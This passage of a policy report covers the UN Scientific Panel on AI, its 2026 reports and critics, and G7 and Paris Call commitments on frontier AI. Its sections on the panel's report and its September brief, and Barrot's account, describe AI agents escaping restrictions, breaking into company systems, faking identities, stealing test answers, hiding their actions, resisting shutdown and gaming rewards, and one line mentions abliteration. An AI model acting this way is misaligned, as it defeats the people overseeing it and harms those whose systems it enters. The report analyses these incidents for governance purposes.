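Britain voted yes and urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures.

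### The members write their own rules

The UN Panel's members had to set its procedures themselves because the Panel, unlike the IPCC, has no plenary of governments to do so. They first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Their first report was due four months later.

Much of the procedure took shape in April, at the panel's first in-person meeting, in Madrid. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, opened it with a call for AI "governed by common rules for all", according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel itself was not allowed to recommend rules.

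Bengio and Ressa explained the working methods to the General Assembly on 19 June. The members had divided themselves into seven working groups, on subjects including the science of AI, the economy and human rights. Each member ranked the groups and joined the one that best suited their expertise. Any member could read another group's drafts or sit in on its meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the text. The whole panel met weekly, and a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, dealt with urgent decisions.

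The members also had to decide what to do if one of them rejected a finding the others supported. They agreed that each member would read the finished report and either sign off on it or refuse. The report would note any refusal at the end, but no member could block publication. Nobody refused in 2026. Members could also challenge wording or add evidence during drafting, and Ressa said that dissent at that stage "stays visible", presumably to other members, since she was describing how they drafted.

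These rules are sensible for 40 people working quickly, and the ban on vetoes avoids the problem that has held up the IPCC's timetable. But the public knows about the rules mainly from what the co-chairs said at one meeting. Britain asked again that day whether the panel would publish its methodology, and neither co-chair answered that part of the question.

### Where governments discuss the findings

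The General Assembly separated the science from the politics by creating two bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups that lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its annual report there. Governments then discuss policy on safety, human rights and access to computing power, and how to make national rules compatible.

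The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a non-binding summary. Under earlier drafts, the Dialogue would have led to a declaration or a resolution on AI governance. The final version only requires the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting to consult governments on "common understandings", which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact.

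Because the panel is separate from the Dialogue, it can refer governments there when they ask for more than it can provide. In June, the Group of 77 and China asked what "concrete recommendation" the panel was considering on access to technology, and China, speaking for itself, hoped for recommendations that were "practical, effective, and actionable". India and Switzerland wanted the panel to stay out of policy. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations, because making them would very quickly turn it political, and that weighing values and preferences was the Dialogue's job.

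The UN's arrangement differs from the three earlier ones mainly in how it divides power between governments and experts.

| | IPCC | GPAI | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the authors | Bureaus of climate experts, mostly from nominations | It has no assessment authors; experts work in groups | The chair, whom Britain chose | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
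| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | Member governments endorse policy advice | The chair | The panel's members |
| How often it reports | Every six or seven years, sometimes longer | No regular assessment | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with thematic briefs |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and ways to limit warming | Policy advice and projects on AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
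| Who must respond | Nobody, but treaty negotiators use the findings | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, but governments discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue |

### What the panel gains and loses without government approval

The panel's design clearly lets it report faster than the IPCC. The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, and they published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than 20 weeks later. The IPCC's two main rounds of review would have taken 16 of those weeks, before governments had approved any of the text.

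Individual governments also cannot easily block the panel's work. The United States opposed its creation but could not delay its report. If the report had needed consensus approval in a plenary, American delegates could have contested every finding about American companies, and China and Russia could have contested findings that embarrassed them.

Ressa told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that delegates should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her account suggests that a group of experts will produce a fair amount of cautious wording even without governments, which critics of the IPCC often blame for the caution in its reports.

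The UN Panel mainly lacks the commitment that governments make when they approve an IPCC summary. No government has accepted anything in the Panel's report. The 117 countries that voted for its members agreed only on who should write the report, and any of them can reject a finding without contradicting itself. This matters most with the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. But an approval session probably would not have won its support, because its delegate objected to the UN doing this work at all.

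The council that Morse and colleagues proposed might have secured some of that commitment with fewer drawbacks. Supportive governments could have endorsed the report over American objections with a two-thirds majority, but the same majority could also have rewritten a finding, which richer countries had wanted to prevent.

Governments also learn from reviewing drafts. An official who has to comment on a chapter about AI and employment must read it, and may ask colleagues in the labour ministry about it. In 2026 delegates had five days between the preliminary report and the Global Dialogue. South Korea had asked to see the report in advance, and Pakistan had wanted early notice of its likely scope, so that delegations could arrive prepared.

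Some of these losses have little to do with approval. IPCC governments agree an outline before the authors start writing, so they argue about a report's purpose at the beginning. The UN Panel's first formal exchange with governments came on 19 June, 12 days before publication, too late for their questions to change much. Costa Rica and Spain had suggested in February 2025 that the Dialogue could propose subjects for the panel to assess, but the final resolution does not mention this. The panel could still ask governments for questions at the start of each year and keep full control of the answers.

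## The United Nations panel's first publications and their critics, 2026

The UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its members first met. By the end of November it had added two shorter briefs, the first about an incident that had ended that summer. Governments had given the panel no rules of procedure and had not allowed it to start slowly, so these texts are a fair test of what 40 scientists can do quickly without government approval.

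Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Maria Ressa, a co-chair, told journalists that they had written the text "in about a month and a half", according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. The figures run to May, which she said already felt like a while ago. Three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the text, and answered to the panel on content. The panel called the result a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so most of the outside scrutiny was to follow publication.

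The main text takes up fewer than 50 pages and covers seven domains.

| Domain | One finding |
| --- | --- |
| AI science and trajectories | The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI tutoring helps or harms pupils depending on how people design it |
| The economy | Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of ten |
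| Security, systems and the environment | Hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Further training made a language model up to 51% more persuasive |
| Flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Machine translation into Tigrinya turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few measure their own effects |

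The evidence behind these findings varies a lot in strength. The tutoring finding is among the best supported because it comes from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with a tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later test, the ordinary chatbot group did worse than students who had never had AI. The guided tutor reduced that harm.

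### Computing power and the doubling time

The panel's best-known finding is that the United States has 75% of the computing capacity of the largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. The panel also counted the notable AI models released in 2025, of which 59 came from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. China therefore produced about a third of the models with 15% of the known computing capacity. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently, or the researchers who compiled the list of clusters may have missed some in China.

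The supply chain is also concentrated further down, where several companies each have at least 80% of the world market for their step. They include ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips; TSMC, which makes those chips; and Nvidia, which designs them. A government that builds its own data centre would still depend on all three.

The other widely quoted number is METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel's chart splits this trend in two, with a doubling every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards. Annual growth therefore rose from roughly 3.5-fold to sixfold. A second index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, also rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

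The two measures agree, which makes the finding more credible, but both mostly cover tasks that a computer can grade, such as coding and mathematics. They therefore don't show that a hospital or ministry can now hand over six times as much of its work to AI as it could a year ago.

The panel mostly reported a lack of proof that people can control these systems. It wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Scientists can rarely guarantee that a complex technology will never fail, so the lack of a guarantee does little to show how likely a disaster is. The laboratory results are more informative, though in July most of them still came from staged situations.

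### How sure the panel was

Unlike the IPCC, the UN Panel used no fixed terms for likelihood and confidence. Its members used "may", "likely" and "potentially" in their everyday senses, so a reader cannot tell whether two findings marked "may" rest on equally good evidence.

The panel was more exact about what it does not know. A closing chapter lists seven areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including jobs, the environment, private groups' use of AI to make biological weapons, and whether any governance instrument works. A minister could use that list to decide which research to pay for.

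Expert disagreement is most visible in the economics chapter. One estimate is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and another is that it will raise national income by 5–7% over the same period. In a scenario where machines do nearly everything, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel says in a footnote that experts in a recent survey disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, rather than how fast it would advance. But Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, told journalists at the launch that economists typically disagree because they have different expectations of AI's progress.

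Bengio also said the report "really hammers" the uncertainty about future progress, and that AI could still plateau. But the chapter on trajectories describes a single sequence, from today's early agents to "self-organizing and self-improving" ones. It mentions shortages of energy and data as obstacles but does not include a scenario in which progress stalls. Five months earlier, the International AI Safety Report, which he also chairs, had set out four scenarios, including stagnation.

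Some of the panel's haste is visible in places where its text does not agree with itself:

- The summary credits automated chemistry labs with a tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery". In the chapters the tenfold increase is in data, and a lab can collect ten times the data without discovering ten times as many materials.
- The 75% American share of the largest known clusters becomes, in a caption, a share of "global artificial intelligence compute capacity".
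- The economics chapter gives experts' median forecast of AI's contribution to productivity as about 1.2% a year. A footnote describes the same figure as productivity growth, which would include every other cause of growth as well.
- Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where they presumably meant "unanimous".

These small errors don't change the panel's main message. But IPCC rules require a summary to match its chapters, and outside review would probably have caught most of the errors.

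### When clear evidence comes too late

The panel's central argument, and the main point of its chapter on governance, is that governments that wait for clear evidence about AI may get it too late to use it. The panel took this idea, called the "evidence dilemma", from the International AI Safety Report.

Bengio said, for example, that a study of AI's effect on employment takes one or two years. At the rates in the panel's chart, the length of task that AI agents can handle would double about two to five times in that period. A sound finding of no effect on wages might therefore describe much weaker systems than the ones employers were buying when it was published.

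Evidence often arrives slowly in public policy. The panel argues that AI is different because capabilities advance faster than regulation, a few companies build the leading systems, and some mistakes are irreversible. Irreversibility is the most important of these reasons, because waiting for better data does relatively little harm if a government can reverse the damage later.

Governments facing the dilemma still have to decide which early warnings to believe, and acting too soon can also do damage. In June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for users worldwide, and officials reversed it after 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel encourages "reckless, discretionary interventions" of this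 kind by dwelling on the failings of existing rules. They wanted the panel to build on the EU's AI Act, the Framework Convention and China's rules on generative AI.

The critics' warning about discretion is sensible, but the panel could not have caused an intervention that came before its report. The panel also wrote that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. The Framework Convention, which was not yet in force, offered little to build on.

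At the launch, Bengio advised decision-makers to choose policies that would make sense whether AI progress stalls or speeds up. Funding independent testing might qualify, since it would be useful in both cases. A ban on a class of models would be harder to defend if progress stopped soon afterward.

### Advice from a panel that gives none

Journalists asked the co-chairs several times why the panel had not recommended anything, such as an international body to check new models before release. Bengio answered much as he had at the General Assembly in June, adding that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted". He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. People who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

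The panel did not entirely avoid prescribing policy. It wrote that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and called a move from policing individual posts to regulating the design of platforms and chatbots "the most urgent governance shift required". It also suggested that a Global Fund on AI, proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, "may help" countries pool resources. IPCC authors would normally write only that a certain goal requires a certain step, and delegates would object if they went further, but nobody at the UN panel had the job of raising such objections.

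The remark about the fund also drew criticism. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* pointed out that a country can build data centres through domestic firms and still rely on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models, so it would gain capacity without much control. The panel had made the same observation about dependence a few lines before it mentioned the fund, which makes the endorsement look like an afterthought. Still, the panel wrote only that the fund "may help", and the article overstates this by calling the fund the panel's "proposed response".

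### Five days before Geneva

When Guterres introduced the report on 1 July, he drew the political conclusion himself, telling governments "Do not wait" (United Nations (2026)). He left before the questions, out of respect for the panel's independence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva five days later.

Delegates had little time, and some lacked the full report in their working language. The UN's page for the report offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full version only in English and French, so a delegation that worked in Arabic or Spanish would have had the warnings without most of the evidence.

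Governments also wanted different things from the panel. The United States had voted against the panel's membership and disputed whether the UN should have any role in governing AI. China had asked for practical recommendations, and the Group of 77 for something concrete on access to technology. Bengio said the gap between countries with and without AI had been "very, very central" for the delegates he met in June.

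The panel gave developing countries options but did not rank them. One option is to use models with downloadable weights, which would let a health ministry keep patients' data in the country and adapt the system to local languages, without the risk that the developer cuts off access. But users can also remove the safeguards from such models, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. The panel credits Chinese developers with much of the recent progress in these models, so China could find support there for its own approach, though Washington could as easily have cited the passage on misuse.

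The panel promised to take account of the Dialogue's outcome and to accept new tasks from governments. Its second brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises in an entry dated 20 November, deals with the subject that developing countries had pressed hardest. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that they can test systems in their own languages with the help of native speakers. The choice of subject suggests that the panel's members were listening, but they had also written a good deal about it in July and might have chosen it anyway.

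### The September brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The panel published its first thematic brief about the incident on 21 September, between seven and twelve weeks after the activity ended, when an IPCC report would still have been in its first round of review.

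The panel could move this fast because others had already investigated. It worked from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR and earlier research, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Without the companies' disclosures, the panel would have had nothing to assess. It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

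It offered two explanations for what had happened. The more ordinary one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that training can leave agents with goals nobody gave them, so that they knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. For example, developers train agents by rewarding high scores, and an agent may learn to get the score without doing the intended task. The two explanations are compatible, since a badly trained agent does more damage on a badly secured network. The agents' actions are well documented, but the claim that they had "goals" is an interpretation of their behaviour, one that is common among researchers in this field.

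The panel concluded from this that stopping the agents once "is no assurance" that people can control more capable ones. It declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it would not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. It gave governments options by describing how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle accidents, but made no recommendations.

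The publicity was less restrained. The press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and quoted a panel member, Qinghua Lu, saying that "we need" to adapt safeguards and develop new ones. Within a day, the UN's news service, in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), reported that the panel had "called" for safeguards to change because "firewalls" were unravelling, although the panel's publication was a review of options.

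The panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version", which at the UN usually means that a text was released before editing and translation were finished. The label does not by itself mean that nobody checked the science, but the panel has no published standard of review that would show who did. The panel promised to post corrected versions at the same address and list the older ones below, which is good practice. An official who quoted the September text in a speech would still have to check whether the sentence had changed.

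Publishing quickly without full review seems worthwhile for an incident like this one. World leaders were meeting in New York that week, and a fully reviewed brief would not have reached them until the spring, after companies had replaced the agents involved. The case for speed is weaker for a subject such as capacity-building, where a few more weeks would have done little harm.

### Whether the definition hides the makers

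In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones and found that people had gradually disappeared from the definitions.

| Text | Where the system's objectives come from | Whether it is "designed" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, 2019 | People define them | Yes |
| OECD, revised 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
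| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The panel instead describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience. Salvaggio objects that this makes software sound like a person and draws attention away from the companies that build it. Governments use UN texts as a reference, so he expects their policies to repeat the omission. He also connects it to Bengio's warnings about catastrophic risk, which he thinks are free advertising for the power of the industry's products.

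Some passages support his view. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, wording that presents flattery as the chatbots' own plan. Companies trained those chatbots on the reactions of users who like to hear that they are right, and could have trained them differently.

But the definition is only a few lines in a report that often names companies. The panel wrote that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The OECD had also removed the words "human-defined" three years earlier. That change was reasonable because regulators worry about systems that pursue objectives nobody chose, and a definition that covered only human-defined objectives might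 leave them out. The panel could have met most of Salvaggio's complaint by adding that people design and deploy these systems.

### Employees, donors and disclosure

Four of the 40 members reportedly work for large American technology companies. The founding resolution allows this, and the panel lists the private sector among its members' backgrounds. Company researchers know about work that their employers have not published, which is useful because the panel complains about the lack of such information, but they are also helping to assess their employers' products.

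Four members could not outvote the other 36, but the panel drafted its chapters in seven working groups averaging fewer than six people each. One company employee could therefore have considerable influence over a chapter before the full panel saw it.

In February, Ukraine objected to the Russian member's role at Sberbank, a large state-owned bank. The panel's report lists Sberbank's GigaChat among notable regional models and mentions AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises, alongside the Bletchley and Paris summits. The same passages name models and events from many other countries, and nothing shows that the Russian member asked for either mention. Readers cannot check whether the member did, because the panel has published neither its members' declarations of interests nor a rule on when members should step aside.

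The panel's funding raises similar questions. The panel thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel does not disclose the amounts or conditions. They also find it awkward that a panel concerned about the exclusion of poorer countries depends on money from three rich governments and a technology fortune, though they say this is not evidence of capture. Their own article shows that disclosure takes little effort. In it, they note that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the outlet publishing them has also received Omidyar money.

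In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published by the British outlet Byline Times on 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had "close ties" to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after his investigation. A conflict of interest means that someone might be tempted to favour a funder, so acknowledging one does not concede that anyone did. A claim that donors shaped the findings would need evidence that a passage was changed or suppressed.

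The report's content is mild evidence against industry capture, because the panel tells governments that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill" and that concentrated markets let firms charge high prices. But critics who share Salvaggio's view think alarm about powerful AI also helps the industry. If praise and warnings both count as favours to AI companies, reading the report can't settle whether the panel has been captured, and published declarations matter more.

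Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish each member's declaration, set up a standing committee on conflicts and adopt rules for recusal. Full publication would be stricter than the IPCC's practice, in which a committee reviews confidential disclosures. The stricter rule seems justified, since few climate scientists work for companies whose products the IPCC assesses. Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel's figures rest on evidence from developers or people close to them. This is only partly fair to the doubling time, because METR is independent of the companies. The complaint applies better to the statement that AI writes 75% of developers' new code, which the panel qualifies with "reportedly".

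### What the 2027 report is due to add

The panel's next annual report should reach governments before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. By then members will have had more than a year to work. They plan to consult outside scientists in a more structured way. They also intend to publish briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, and possibly on AI in courts, finance and space.

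Several of these subjects come directly from their list of gaps. The brief on governance instruments may be the most useful to governments, which have written dozens of codes and laws with little evidence about which ones change what companies do. The panel's published plans do not mention a confidence scale, a procedure for recording dissent on particular findings, or the release of members' declarations.

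## The G7 under the French presidency and the Paris Call, 2026

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the leaders' summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June. The leaders held a session on AI with the heads of companies that build it. Shortly before the summit, the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an export-control directive. The directive lasted 18 days and was probably still in force when the leaders met.

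The other members had spent years disagreeing about how strictly to regulate AI companies, and now also faced the risk that a decision in Washington could cut off their banks and hospitals from a model overnight. At Evian, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, whose name suggests it would let chosen allies keep using models that the United States withheld from others. That would secure the allies' supply without making the models any safer. It would also give a lot of power to whoever chose the partners, which for most frontier models would be the American government.

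### What the leaders asked for at Evian

The G7 leaders dealt with frontier AI in one paragraph of an economic statement that is mostly about energy, trade and imbalances between economies. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement as partner countries.

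These are modest tasks with no deadline. A finance minister could fulfil the request by adding AI to the agenda of a meeting already scheduled. Finance was still a sensible place to start, because banks in different countries depend on much of the same software, and a model that quickly finds flaws in it could endanger many banks at once.

The economic statement contains nothing about a shared AI law, the Hiroshima code or trusted partners. An economic text is not the obvious place for them, and the G7 had not abandoned the code, since in 2026 it also noted that more companies were reporting under it. The leaders did write about reducing "excessive dependencies" in critical technologies and about the risk of "technology leakage", in a passage on unfair trade practices, a complaint that G7 countries usually direct at China. They did not mention that several of them had just learned how much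 they depended on an American supplier.

### The calls and the accord of September

Two sets of incidents that summer made governments return to the subject with more urgency. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, described them in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He dated the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face to 9–13 July and said the models were trying to steal the answers to an exercise. He also said that several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which like OpenAI's models should not have had internet access, entered a company's systems without permission and created false identities to try to release malicious code. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

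On 21 September, the day the UN Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, the leaders of 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen issued a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the prime ministers of Canada, Singapore and Spain, the German chancellor, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The leaders wanted companies to adopt safety protocols that included "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

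Their most ambitious request was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. The thresholds are the difficult part, because somebody would have to decide which test results count, and developers hold most of the relevant data.

France did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique noted at the time in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council in September, and Barrot used it to call a meeting on AI that same week, on 23 September. The Council had first discussed AI in 2023, but this time it heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The briefing took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control, Reuters reported in *AI leaders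 warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

The speakers made fairly specific proposals, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises:

- Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
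- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of weaknesses. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as well as ways for states to assess frontier models.

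Xinhua identifies Bengio as co-chair of the UN Panel, which makes no recommendations. He is free to express his own opinions, and governments would lose something if he didn't. But a delegate who heard him ask for international agreements might not have known whether he was speaking for himself or for the panel's 40 members.

The White House instead reached a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September. Under deadlines set later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. No other government is a party to the accord, so it does little for regulators in Japan or Canada beyond covering companies that sell the same models there.

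### How the Paris Call came about

President Macron convened about 50 people on 9 November, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. They included heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The French presidency published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Any government or company could choose whether to sign the Paris Call. Although France was chairing the G7, the Call was not a G7 text and did not need American consent. France and Canada had taken the same approach in 2019, when they went ahead with their AI partnership without the United States. Signatories said the Call built on earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima Process, the Evian meeting, the Security Council session and the September Call.

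The Call is also separate from the Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), published the same week, on 10 November. That charter belongs to a coalition for children's rights and protection in the age of AI, and signing one document did not commit a company to the other.

### What each signatory promised

The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It has three main commitments, and the wording varies a lot in strength within each.

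| Who | Commits or agrees to | Only recognises or acknowledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All signatories | Set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management; publish non-sensitive findings; comply with national safety standards | The value of better incident reporting, and of exploring a mechanism for cooperation |
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | The need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage |
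| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support outside evaluation "where appropriate"; be able to shut models down | The risk that people remove a model's safeguards; the importance of continuous monitoring and internal testing |

The declaration sets no deadlines for these commitments, and it has no secretariat, budget or procedure for checking whether signatories keep them.

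Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on existing frameworks. It should focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from more autonomous models, including loss of control. The signatories expect help from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government testing institutes work together.

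The declaration's most useful promise is probably that signatories will publish their evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. If they do, readers could compare two companies' models directly, which the reports under the Hiroshima code rarely allow. But the promise covers only "non-sensitive" findings, and the declaration does not define the term. A developer could therefore withhold results that are merely embarrassing, as well as those it has good reason to withhold, such as a test showing how well its model plans an attack on a power grid.

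**Responsibility.** Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on the country, although the wording seems the firmest in the declaration. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the EU's AI Act supplies some requirements. Britain has no dedicated AI law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have their headquarters in the United States, which did not sign, so the promise may come to require little more of them than the standards expected under the White House accord.

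Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". The inclusion of training and internal use matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in training and testing. The Council of Europe's treaty mostly exempts that stage, so the voluntary text covers more than the binding treaty on this point. Companies that release weights can only commit to shutting down models within their control, since they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

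Signatories were more cautious about open models in general. Developers "acknowledge" the risk from "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They add that any response should preserve the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety, but they make no specific commitments. Hugging Face and Mistral AI, which both depend on open models, would have had trouble signing a much stronger text.

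Independent evaluation comes with even more qualifications. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models can carry on as before, while one that does not could argue that not allowing outside tests is its existing practice.

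**Sharing information.** The signatories describe rapid alert systems as "essential" but do not commit to building one. They see value in classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If another agent breaks out of a test environment, its developer should tell somebody in good time under the Call, but nobody has settled whom to tell, how soon, or which incidents are serious enough. By comparison, a cybersecurity bill that the British government intends to pass would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines.

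Governments took on one clear duty of their own: to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. Some countries may need new legislation to keep this promise, because a ministry cannot by itself stop an employer from firing someone who uses such a channel.

### Who signed and who did not

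Official lists differ slightly, because governments were still joining after the first ones went online. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from 9 November, names six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom:

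- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The Japanese developer Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but is missing without explanation from the Dutch one, which also omits the civil society groups. In the French and Dutch versions of the text, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version omits verification. This changes little in practice, because the word does not reappear in any of the commitments.

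Among the G7's participants, only Canada signed both the September Call, at its launch, and the Paris Call.

| G7 participant | September Call, at launch | Paris Call, by 10 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| Italy | No | No |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |
| European Union | Yes, through von der Leyen | No |

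Germany and von der Leyen had asked for mandatory testing seven weeks earlier, so strictness was probably not why they did not support the Paris text. The overall pattern is harder to explain with a common reason. Of the 20 countries behind the September Call, 15 did not support the Paris text in November, including Spain, Kenya and Singapore. Some may not have been at the meeting, and both texts remained open to new supporters.

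According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Amazon, Nvidia, Elon Musk's xAI and all the Chinese developers are also missing from the official lists. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had all accepted the American deadlines by early December, so they are willing to make voluntary safety promises, at least to their own government.

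The companies that signed range from OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models in the world, to Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian, but neither country's government joined the Call. Mistral is a useful addition because it had never published a report under the Hiroshima code.

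### Whether the Call has any teeth

The French AI safety group CeSIA said that it lacks them, according to Stanciuc, whose article also notes that there are no shared risk limits. A shared limit would be a rule such as "no company may release a model that gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon", together with an agreed test for it. Without such a limit, two signatories could get the same alarming result, and one could release its model while the other held it back, without either breaking its word.

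OpenAI's Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems unless they had strong evidence of safety. Seven weeks later, OpenAI was among the signatories of a less strict declaration, which would let it build systems without that evidence if it disclosed the known risks and could shut the models down.

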